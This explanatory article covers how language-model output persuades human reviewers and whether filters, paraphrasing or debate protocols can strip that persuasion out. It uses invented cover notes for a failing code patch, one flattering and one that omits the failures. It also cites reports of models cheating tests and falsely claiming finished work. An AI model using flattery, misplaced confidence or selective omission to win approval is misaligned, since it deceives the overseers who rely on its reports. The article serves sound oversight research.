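# How language model text persuades human reviewers, and whether the persuasion can be filtered out

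## Reviewers, their weaknesses, and the ways a text can use them

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write answers, computer code, research reports and explanations, and a human reviewer has to decide whether to accept them. The reviewer can misjudge the work because it is hard to check, or because the text's tone, arrangement or choice of facts makes it more convincing than its substance justifies. Researchers in AI safety care about this kind of persuasion because people rely on human review to keep bad work out of use, and developers train models on reviewers' approval.

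A *reviewer* is anyone who must judge whether a model's output is correct or acceptable, often with less expertise or time than the task needs. Developers pay some reviewers, known as raters, to score or compare outputs during training. Programmers review a model's code before it goes into a product, referees review papers that a model helped to write, and doctors and lawyers check a model's advice before they act on it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage of the process, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems and supervising their work. The bottlenecks they list include limited attention and limited expertise, since people run out of time and cannot verify what they do not understand.

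Raters influence a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They score or compare the model's outputs, and training pushes it towards outputs that people, or a second model that predicts people's preferences, rate highly. The procedure doesn't distinguish approval earned by good work from approval earned by good presentation, so training for approval can produce persuasive habits. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when such outputs make them less sceptical.

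### Raters who know less than the model

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the rater's position. A model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle, though perhaps not at a glance. One or more raters state which outputs they prefer, and developers train the model on those judgements. The model knows more about the task than the raters or any other AI systems that may help them.

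The danger in this setting is systematic error. Averaging many ratings removes most random mistakes, but mistakes that lean in one direction remain, and the model learns from them. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error, and gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading code whether it will run.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone, by reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, an assistant model might help the rater, or two strong models might argue against each other while the rater decides which is right.

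How much a reviewer needs such help depends on the task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a future system. On those tasks, approval is poor evidence of correctness, and training on it leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A code patch with automated tests is close to crisp. This makes it a good worked example, because the right verdict is not in dispute and a mistaken approval must come from how the reviewer reached it.

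### Content, framing and exploits

The *content* of a text is its checkable claims, data, code and reasoning. Its *framing* is how that content is presented: tone, confidence, order, emphasis, length, and appeals to authority or emotion. An *exploit* is a feature of a text that raises approval by acting on a known human weakness rather than by improving the work. Many exploits are matters of framing, but a writer can also raise approval by choosing which facts to include, which is a choice about content.

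Not all persuasion is suspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an output rationally persuasive when it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It calls an output manipulative when it is likely to convince people by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition of manipulation depends on likely effects, while an older one that the paper quotes requires an intention to influence someone covertly. The older definition would be hard to apply to a language model without first settling whether the model has intentions.

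*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) also separates rational persuasion from *non-rational persuasion*, which works through social, emotional or cognitive biases, but it treats deception as a separate category. Explicit deception uses false statements. Implicit deception works by *selective omission*, which leads the reader to a false belief by leaving out contrary evidence, even if every sentence is true.

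Selective omission is a problem for any scheme that treats rational persuasion as safe, because sound reasoning from incomplete facts can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who reasons well from what they know but harms a child by feeding them a nutritious meal, because nobody mentioned the child's allergy. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session.

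### One patch, three cover notes

Suppose a programmer asks a model to rewrite the function that adds up invoices in a company's billing software. Company policy is to accept the new version only if it passes all 20 automated tests. The model submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) that passes 18. In test 14, a refund larger than the original charge comes out with the wrong sign, and in test 19, an invoice in two currencies stops the program. The reviewer should send the patch back, but has ten minutes, does not rerun the tests, and relies on a skim of the code and the model's cover note.

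The *plain note* is a full report:

> This patch rewrites the function that adds up invoices. It passes 18 of 20 tests. In test 14, a refund larger than the original charge comes out with the wrong sign. In test 19, an invoice in two currencies stops the program. The cause of both failures is unknown.

The *flattering note* has the same facts in a confident and complimentary wrapping:

> Your specification was exceptionally clear, and it shows in the result. This patch rewrites the function that adds up invoices and passes an impressive 18 of 20 tests. Only two still fail: test 14, where a refund larger than the original charge comes out with the wrong sign, and test 19, where an invoice in two currencies stops the program. The cause of both failures is unknown, but a reviewer of your experience will see at once how strong this patch is.

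The *selective note* is calm, and every word of it is true:

> This patch rewrites the function that adds up invoices. Test 1 (single charge), test 2 (discount), test 3 (sales tax), test 4 (empty invoice) and test 5 (rounding) all pass.

A reviewer who accepts the patch after reading any of these notes makes a *wrong approval*, often called a false positive in research papers. The flattering note encourages this mistake through non-rational persuasion, but a careful reader can ignore the compliments and find both failures. The selective note has no compliments and omits the failures, so even a careful reader can't find them there, and rewriting the note in a neutral tone would not help.

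This situation is plausible. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Because these tasks were impossible, the rates should not be taken as typical of ordinary tasks.

### Six weaknesses

Most of the weaknesses below arise because checking a text takes time and effort. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) observes that raters look for shortcuts, and so tend to judge by qualities they can see at once, such as fluency, rather than those that are harder to verify, such as factual accuracy. Each shortcut works reasonably well in ordinary life, which is presumably why people keep using it.

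Text tends to feel truer when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, described in *Processing of veracity cues*, participants judged true and false statements in black or yellow lettering on a white background. They rated the legible black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones only at chance level. Wording can have a similar effect. In one experiment covered by *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. The usual explanation, given by Hassan and Barber (2021) in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that fluency and truth often go together, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. The cue has some basis, since a coherent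 argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice the feeling of ease more than its source. In the billing example, a smoothly written note can make the patch itself seem better tested.

Repetition is the best-studied source of fluency. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pooled 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants and found that repeated statements seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations after correction for publication bias, which is a small effect. Few of the studies were preregistered, though those with a higher risk of bias did not report noticeably different effects. There is much less research on visual legibility, and a cover note differs from a one-line trivia statement in many ways, so the size of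 the effect on real reviewers remains a guess.

A second shortcut is to treat confidence as a sign of competence. In the experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that his stated chances roughly matched the outcomes, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and his confidence influenced how much they thought he knew. Trusting confidence has a rationale. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes a "confidence heuristic" in which people are confident when they know they are right, and their confidence persuades others. In The Conversation, the researchers cite a mathematical proof that a group will reach the right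 answers if everyone expresses as much confidence as they have and weighs what others say accordingly. The proof depends on people expressing their confidence honestly, but a model can easily add "clearly" or "without doubt" to a patch note, regardless of the code's quality.

In 2010, Karmarkar and Tormala proposed that experts persuade better when they admit uncertainty. A direct replication with about a thousand participants found no support for this. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, which is consistent with the rival account, the confidence heuristic.

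Studies of model output also suggest that readers trust confident answers more, though some of the effects are modest. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to answer assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked 800 people to each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a pictured scene and report whether it contained an error. Readers reported an error in 47.0% of cases when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear to combine sound and flawed explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false reports of errors, although the researchers saw the clearest effect where the explanation left something out. In *When Should I Trust This?*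 (2026), participants rated answers labelled high-confidence as only slightly more accurate than answers labelled low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62).

Feedback can correct misplaced confidence, but reviewers often lack it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that people rely on an adviser's confidence when feedback on accuracy is unavailable or costly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and an always-right one 67%. When they did not, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time. The reviewer of the billing patch may get no feedback until a customer receives an oversized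 refund months later.

Reviewers can mistake length for thoroughness. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's answers with short, medium or long explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers themselves. The reason for this effect is less well established than for fluency, but a plausible explanation is that length suggests effort, and readers can see length without understanding the text. The finding concerns single explanations. In a comparison of human and AI advisers, Jones and colleagues found no link between the number of messages in a conversation and its success. The selective note uses length on a small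 scale, since naming five tests one by one can look more diligent than giving only the figure "18 of 20".

Deference to authority has the longest research record of the six. Since the work of Hovland and Weiss in 1951, psychologists have found that a message persuades better when its source seems expert, trustworthy or likeable. Experts are usually right, and deferring to them saves the work of checking. A model might use this by claiming in a patch note that its new function follows a pattern senior engineers recommend. It is doubtful that such claims work for language models. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, appeals to authority were associated with failure to persuade. However, models used them more often when the participant already disagreed, and the association was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other tactics. Flattery and misleading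 statements remained associated with success. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so flattery may partly be a response to people who were already being persuaded. Models may also have less need to appeal to authority, since participants trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, perhaps because the AI explanations were better or because of who seemed to be giving them.

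The psychologists' "framing effect" is narrower than framing as defined above, and occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, for which El-Sayed and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman. A reviewer may well be readier to accept the billing patch after reading "90% of tests pass" than after reading "one test in ten fails", though both describe it equally well. Related distortions include anchoring, where an early number pulls later estimates towards it, and satisficing, where a person stops searching once something looks good enough. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that these distortions contaminate the feedback used in training, but add that researchers have rarely applied the literature to judgements of free text.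 Applying it to cover notes therefore means extrapolating from simpler choices.

Confirmation bias, the last of the six, is the tendency to scrutinize a welcome conclusion less than an unwelcome one. A reviewer who wants the billing project finished will look less hard for a reason to delay it. In the study by Park and colleagues, people who agreed more with the model's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. The correlation was weak (r = −0.29), and the researchers do not claim that agreement made people less attentive. Spotting an error could easily have led people to agree less.

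The same experiment gives some idea of how likely a reviewer is to catch the selective note. The researchers planted one flaw in each faulty explanation. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of explanations that had none. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Still, a missing test result, unlike a contradiction, leaves nothing on the page for a reader to point to.

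## Arguments about whether framing can be separated from content

A *filter* is a step between the model and the reviewer that flags, blocks or rewrites persuasive text. If framing can be fully separated from content, a filter can remove the persuasion and pass on everything the reviewer needs. The standard for a filter that rewrites is *content preservation*, the degree to which the new text keeps every claim, number and qualification of the original. Researchers have begun to measure how well real rewriters preserve content, but much of the disagreement is about what even a perfect rewriter could achieve.

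### The case for filtering

In the simplest proposal, a weaker model rephrases the strong model's text, and the reviewer sees only the rephrased version. Developers have more reason to trust the weaker model because it is less capable of carrying out a scheme of its own or colluding with the strong model. Dassanayake and colleagues, who study how a company's own AI system might manipulate its employees, call this protocol paraphrasing. The weaker model tries to keep the meaning of a message while removing stylistic and rhetorical elements that could sway the reader.

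There are good reasons to think a rewriter can remove persuasive framing. Rephrasing a text usually takes less skill than producing it, so a model that could never have written the billing patch can still delete "your specification was exceptionally clear". A rewriter that turns every output into the same flat prose would also remove unfamiliar tricks of tone along with familiar ones, without having to recognise them as manipulation. Recognising them could be very difficult if a strong model finds weaknesses in people that psychologists have not yet described. Many of reviewers' weaknesses also involve features that a rewriter can change, such as fluency, confidence and length.

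A stricter version limits the strong model's output to mathematical proofs, code and plain scientific text. Developers could enforce some of these limits with a grammar, a set of rules that blocks any word that would break the permitted format. A computer can check a formal proof and run code against tests, so the reviewer's impressions matter less for these outputs.

Developers would also have to avoid training the strong model on reviewers' reactions to the rewritten text. Otherwise training would reward any persuasion that remained after the rewriting, and the strong model could gradually learn to write text that stays persuasive when rewritten.

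An imperfect filter can still be worth using. AISI expects that systems for controlling untrusted models will usually begin with automated filters and rewriting, and that people will eventually have to confirm any costly action that results. In such a system, a rewriter is worth having if it prevents enough wrong approvals to justify the content it loses.

### What rewriting does to the three cover notes

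The plain note in the billing example would come out of a rewriter much as it went in. The flattering note would lose its compliments and become the plain note, almost word for word. The selective note might come out like this:

> This patch rewrites the function that adds up invoices. It passes the tests for a single charge, a discount, sales tax, an empty invoice and rounding.

The filtered version is shorter but just as misleading. The reviewer still learns of five passes and no failures, and might read less carefully if told that a filter has cleaned the text. Preserving the content more faithfully doesn't help, because the rewritten text would still lack whatever the author left out.

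Restricting the output to code would remove all three notes. The reviewer would no longer see the flattery or the one-sided list of passes, but would also lose the plain note's honest report of two failures, and would have ten minutes to find a sign error by reading code. If plain scientific text were also allowed, the selective note would be allowed unchanged. A form with a space for each of the 20 test results would be more useful. A model could still lie on the form, but the reviewer would notice if it left out 15 results. This works because the company has already decided in its policy which facts matter.

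Dassanayake and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2025. They expect paraphrasing to work best against non-rational persuasion, which may depend on how a message presents its information, and to be "very ineffective" against rational persuasion and deception, which work largely through the message's meaning. They base this judgement on reasoning, offer the protocol as an idea for future work, and write that nobody has yet shown empirically that it works.

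It's often good that rational persuasion gets through. A filter that blocked sound arguments would raise a *false alarm*, which means treating honest text as manipulative. But a weak argument can look just like a sound one. For example, a cover note might argue that the failure in test 14 should not delay the release because refunds larger than the original charge are rare. A rewriter can restate this argument in neutral language, but it can't check whether the argument is sound without the company's refund records.

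### Hedges and emphasis

The flattering note is an easy case for a rewriter because its compliments have nothing to do with the patch. Other kinds of framing carry information. Take the sentence "The sign error in test 14 probably comes from the rounding step." A rewriter that removes the hedge might produce either of these:

> The sign error in test 14 comes from the rounding step.

> The cause of the sign error in test 14 is unknown.

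Deleting "probably" from a claim makes it more confident than the author was, and deleting the whole claim throws away a useful lead. To preserve the content, the rewriter has to leave the word alone. But then it also has to keep a "probably" that only makes a model's text sound modest, and it can't add one where the omission makes the text sound sure. A percentage would be more precise, but someone else would have to provide it because the rewriter has no way of knowing it.

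Emphasis causes similar trouble. The flattering note contains the words "Only two still fail". Here "only" expresses a view about how many failures one should expect, which a filter can perhaps do without. "Still" is another matter, as a smaller example shows:

> Test 14 still fails.

> Test 14 fails.

The word "still" in the first sentence suggests that the old function failed the same test. If it did, the patch has made nothing worse for customers with large refunds, whereas a new fault would be a reason to keep using the old function. A filter that removes "still" as a matter of style deletes this claim about the old code, but keeping the word may pass on a false suggestion. Only someone who has tested the old code would know whether the suggestion is true.

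### Order, comparison and the choice between equivalent sentences

The order of a sentence can imply a claim that none of its words states:

> The developer changed the rounding step and test 14 failed.

> Test 14 failed and the developer changed the rounding step.

If a note reports a change and then a failure, most readers would take it to mean that the change caused the failure, but if the failure comes first, they would take the change to be an attempted repair. A rewriter that moves failures to the top of every note, to stop models from burying them, could therefore make a change that caused a failure look like an attempt to fix it.

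Framing is also hard to separate from content in comparisons. "The new function fails fewer tests than the old one" reports progress but omits the number of failures. "The new function fails two tests" gives the number but omits the progress. A reviewer might want both facts, but a rewriter that has only one of these sentences cannot supply the missing fact.

It seems safer to swap two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as "the patch passes 18 of 20 tests" and "the patch fails 2 of 20 tests". Whether the reader loses anything in the swap depends on why people react to the two sentences differently, and psychologists disagree about that. Their standard example is minced beef, which people rate more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Leong (2017) describes two explanations that treat this reaction as a bias. One is that "lean"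 has pleasant associations. The other, called query theory, is that the word leads people to look for favourable evidence first and so to retrieve more of it overall. Neither the associations nor the order of retrieval affects the value of the beef. If one of these explanations is right, a filter could use the same wording for every note and the reader would lose nothing.

On a rival account, known as information leakage, the speaker's choice of words is itself evidence. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" implies that minced beef is typically less lean, while "25% fat" implies that it is typically less fatty, and that listeners reasonably draw these inferences. By the same reasoning, a programmer who writes "passes 18 of 20" may be hinting that patches at this stage usually do worse, and one who writes "fails 2 of 20" that they usually do better. Sher and McKenzie (2006),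 in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, introduced the term "information equivalence" for pairs of descriptions where a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Logically equivalent descriptions aren't always information equivalent, so a filter that preserves only logical content can still remove information the reader would have used.

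Readers may also not know that two descriptions are equivalent. Fisher, a researcher at University College London, argues that for this reason many apparent framing effects may not be irrational. "The patch passes 18 tests" and "the patch fails two tests" are equivalent only to someone who knows there are 20 tests. A reviewer who doesn't know the total has good reason to react differently to them.

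Philosophers have had a related debate about nudges, which are small changes to the setting of a choice that steer people towards what is good for them. *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* argues that a well-designed nudge engages reasoning, because it presents reasons to mental mechanisms whose job is to respond to them. Both critics and supporters of nudges tend to assume that they bypass reasoning. If the paper is right, a filter that removes helpful emphasis withholds a reason. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, also holds that a nudged person can reason well, since many mental shortcuts are good rules to reason with. But he warns that a designer can rely on people's good reasoning to lead them towards the designer's own ends.

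In one of Parmer's examples, a surgeon suspects that her patient will give too much weight to the difficulties that follow an operation. She could tell him that the operation leaves four out of five comparable patients free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five continue to suffer from it. Either way, she will also tell him about the difficulties. A filter could print both figures, just as it could write "18 tests pass and 2 fail". This remedy is easy and probably the best available, but it removes anything the patient could have learned about the surgeon's opinion from her choice of words.

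A good argument for filtering is that wording conveys useful information when speaker and listener are cooperating, and a model that has learned to win approval may not be cooperating with its reviewer. Leong (2018), in a conference poster, reports that when the two sides had to compete, speakers stopped choosing their wording in the informative way and listeners stopped drawing different inferences from it. A filter would have removed very little useful information in that setting. But those listeners adjusted without a filter, presumably because they understood the situation. The reviewer of a cover note usually can't tell whether the model's choice of words is a helpful hint or a bid for approval.

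### Tone as evidence of reliability

People who are not experts can often judge whether to trust an expert's message from features such as its tone, confidence and crispness, according to the AISI research agenda. A filter that standardises tone takes this away from them. Compare two reports of the same failure:

> Test 19 stops the program, and I can't work out why.

> Test 19 stops the program for reasons not yet determined.

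The first sounds like someone who is stuck, and a sensible manager would send a colleague to help. The second could come from an orderly investigation or from no investigation. Once a filter has put every note into the second style, readers struggle to tell careful authors from careless ones.

How much this matters depends on whether a model's tone is related to its reliability. AISI treats that as an open question and asks whether models in expert domains give off similar signals, possibly ones that researchers could read with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A model can sound sure whether or not its code works, so tone is probably weaker evidence from a model than from a colleague, and the case for filtering tone is stronger than the case for filtering hedges. A filter might also be able to replace tone with better evidence, such as a record of how often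 the model's past patches worked.

### Restoring what a text leaves out

To repair the selective note, a filter would have to add something to it. There are two ways it might rewrite the list of passes:

> The patch passes tests 1 to 5.

> The patch passes tests 1 to 5. The note gives no results for tests 6 to 20.

The second version is an improvement, and the filter needs only the total number of tests, 20, to produce it. To add that tests 14 and 19 fail, the filter would have to run them. That is easy enough for a billing patch, but a filter that runs the tests is doing the reviewer's job and hardly needs the cover note.

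Most texts have no list of required facts to compare them against. A research report may leave out a failed experiment, a relevant earlier study or an alternative explanation of the results, and a filter can't count the omissions without a list of what could have been included. Dassanayake and colleagues propose a protocol called inquiry, in which a second model questions the first and lets through only the claims that the first can defend. They expect it to be most valuable against deception, since a false claim can be hard to substantiate. But all five claims in the selective note are true, and the model could easily defend them.

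They recognise this problem and argue that the inquiring model can catch an omission only if it has access to the same knowledge as the author and notices that something is absent. A weaker model may be easier to trust, but it might have all the same files and still miss an implication that the stronger one can see. A second copy of the strong model would know enough, but it would be as hard to trust as the author because the two copies might collude, and inquiry makes collusion easier by requiring them to interact. Questioning every claim would also take too much work, so someone has to decide which ones matter enough to question.

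The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that highlighting some evidence and ignoring other evidence may often be enough to persuade people without explicit lies, though its author admits to not justifying this very strongly. In the post's main scenario, a politician asks an AI system for the evidence against one of the system's claims, and it supplies the weakest counterarguments available. The scenario assumes a system that is far more capable than today's and is deliberately trying to deceive, but the warning about relying on the same source for both sides of a question also applies to much more ordinary cases, such as a reviewer asking the model that wrote the billing patch whether there is anything else to know.

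### A theorem on the difficulty of filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that there are harmful outputs that no efficient filter can catch. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, which cannot be sped up.

The theorem on outputs is as follows. For any language model M and any prompt x, there exist another model M′, which takes about as long to run, and a measure of harm, with two properties:

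- The measure counts every answer that M′ gives to a harmful prompt as harmful.
- No efficient filter can distinguish those answers from M's answers to x, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Here, the harmfulness of a text is a number that is zero if the text is benign and grows with the harm that eventually results when people use it. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure while operating, although both may have learned from examples or a rough description of it. Calculating it can also take far longer than either has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. They also point out that a filter is trivial to build if the harm is easy to recognise in an output.

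They also prove that a filter that runs much faster than the model can't always detect harmful user prompts and that, under further assumptions, a filter that edits prompts can't always make them safe. They conclude that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability, and that filters need access to a model's internal workings.

The theorem applies only partly to persuasion. It proves that an unfilterable model can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The theorem on outputs is about detecting harm, and the theorem on editing is about prompts. Neither clearly covers the proposal to rephrase everything a model writes without detecting anything.

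Another limit is that flattery and false confidence have to work on a person in the few minutes it takes to read a text. A feature that would take enormous computation to uncover can't sway a busy programmer, so a filter should be able to find most of what the programmer would respond to. The theorem is more relevant to whether the approved work is bad, which a filter can't always tell from the text, however much of the persuasion it detects. Ball and colleagues even claim that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately to execute it in the world. For the billing patch, that can mean running 20 tests on a spare computer, but there is no similarly easy way to try out the business plan.

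### Tolerating human error instead of removing it

A proposal from May 2025 takes a different approach. It leaves human mistakes where they are and looks for a procedure that reaches the right verdict in spite of them. The setting is a debate between two models, which break a hard question down into smaller ones for a human judge. The proposal represents the human as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. The function returns a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on another day. Asking repeatedly averages out this noise but not systematic error, so the proposal also assumes that, for questions drawn from some distribution μ, H is wrong on at most a small fraction ε. It does not require anyone to know which questions H gets wrong.

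One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob gets an unusual privilege. He chooses a rule R that marks some questions with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can overwrite the answer with anything he likes. His only constraint is that he may not mark too many:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

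Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice claims that the billing patch is ready, and her case depends on the human agreeing that five passed tests show the whole function works. Bob overwrites that answer and she loses. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is a case that would survive Bob overwriting any ten answers. Because people are wrong on at most ten questions, such a case would also survive the correction of every human mistake. Alice therefore gains nothing by leading the human into an error, and nobody has to find or rewrite the persuasive sentence.

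This has an advantage over a weak rewriter because Bob can be as capable as Alice, and so is more likely to identify what she left out. The practical details are less settled. Bob's rule may be far too large to write down, so the designers would keep a frozen copy of Bob, ask it about each question as it came up, and spot-check that it didn't mark too many. It is also unclear how much of the result applies to debaters with limited ability.

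The scheme can also reject true claims. If a true claim depends on only a few specialised questions, Bob can overwrite all of them, because they are a tiny share of all questions. This assumes that he chooses his rule after hearing the claim.

A more serious objection concerns μ, the distribution of questions used to measure the errors. Designers might estimate how often people get ordinary questions wrong, but trained debaters influence which questions come up and may concentrate on strange ones where people do badly. Suppose people correctly answer 99% of a million ordinary questions, and the debate keeps returning to the other 10,000. The human is then wrong nearly every time, even though the assumption about ordinary questions is true. If Bob's allowance is 1% of ordinary questions, he can overwrite the answers to almost all the questions asked in the debate, and Alice can't establish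 anything. If his allowance is 1% of the questions asked in the debate, it is far too small to cover the human's errors. Designers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still be assuming that people rarely get them wrong.

Choosing ε is difficult for a similar reason, since many important questions have no answer key. Designers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and see how often the original answers were wrong. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, which sets the margin for error based on what the work can tolerate rather than what safety requires.

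### When the errors are not rare

Human errors may be common in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research. Agents and people would combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and catastrophically wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because the research involves many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

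Researchers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge how much the results mean. Even routine-looking work involves judgement. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. It could report the same experiment in two ways:

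> The model never deceived its tester in 500 trials.

> The model never deceived its tester in 500 trials, all of which resembled its training.

A filter could produce the second sentence from the first only if it knew about the resemblance and understood why it mattered.

Combining studies raises the same problem on a larger scale. The same results could be summarised as "ten studies found no hidden goal" or as "ten studies that share an untested assumption found no hidden goal". Neither sentence is false or uses loaded language, but the shared assumption can greatly change how much the results show. If each study has an even chance of missing a real hidden goal, ten independent studies will all miss it about once in a thousand times. If the shared assumption makes the studies succeed or fail together, they will all miss it half the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to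 be more common in research done by AI agents, because the agents share training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

They also expect the errors to be harder to spot than those in human research, partly because agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

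Scientists have always made errors of judgement. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has generally progressed because later work exposes earlier mistakes, but they worry that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. As evidence, they cite examples of current models overselling incomplete work and producing compelling but false proofs, though they don't measure how often such errors get past alignment researchers.

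If they are right, the problem is as serious for debate as for filters, because a protocol that tolerates only a small fraction of human errors offers little protection on questions where people are usually wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

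## Training experiments: does rewarding approval teach models to mislead?

If reviewers approve some bad work because it is persuasive, then training a model on their approval should make it more persuasive as well as better at its tasks. A simple equation shows how the gain might divide between the two. Suppose that the approval an output receives is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness:

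a = q + s

All three quantities count points above or below the average output, so each has a mean of zero. Suppose also that q and s are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with standard deviations σq and σs, which measure how much outputs differ in quality and in persuasiveness. The expected quality of an output with approval a is then:

E[q | a] = a · σq² / (σq² + σs²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in approval that comes from quality. If σq = σs = 1, the fraction is one half, so an output with approval two points above average is, on average, one point better in quality and one point more persuasive. If σs rises to 2, the fraction falls to one fifth, and an output with the same approval is, on average, only 0.4 points better in quality.

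Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval. If σs is 1, the chosen answer will on average be 1.8 points above the mean in both quality and persuasiveness. If σs is 2, it will on average be 1.1 points above the mean in quality and 4.5 points above it in persuasiveness. Choosing by quality alone would have raised quality by an average of 2.5 points.

Several things can make σs large relative to σq. The task may be too hard for the model, so its attempts are all about equally poor and differ mainly in how they read. Tone and length are also easy to vary between attempts. If the work is hard to check, reviewers' scores respond only weakly to quality, which has the same effect on the equation as a small σq.

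In this model, selecting for approval always improves quality somewhat. Quality would fall only if it were negatively correlated with persuasiveness, with a correlation below −σq/σs, which is −0.5 in the example where σs is 2. This could happen if, say, invented statistics made answers more convincing and less accurate.

Real training adjusts a model's habits gradually. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF, which multiplies the original probability of each answer y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y), then rescales the results to add up to one:

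new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(βr(y))

The number β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward answers with a higher reward, r. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when e^(βr) is larger, on average, for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct the user. Raters who like agreement can produce this gap, because the reward comes from their comparisons.

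The size of the increase also depends on how often the model agreed before training. Suppose β is 1 and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer. A model that agreed with a false belief half the time before training would agree 73% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time. A model that almost always corrected the belief before training is therefore fairly safe, at least under moderate pressure. The danger is greatest on questions where the model often gave both kinds of answer, and reviewers often need help with those questions too.

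### Raters who see only part of what happened

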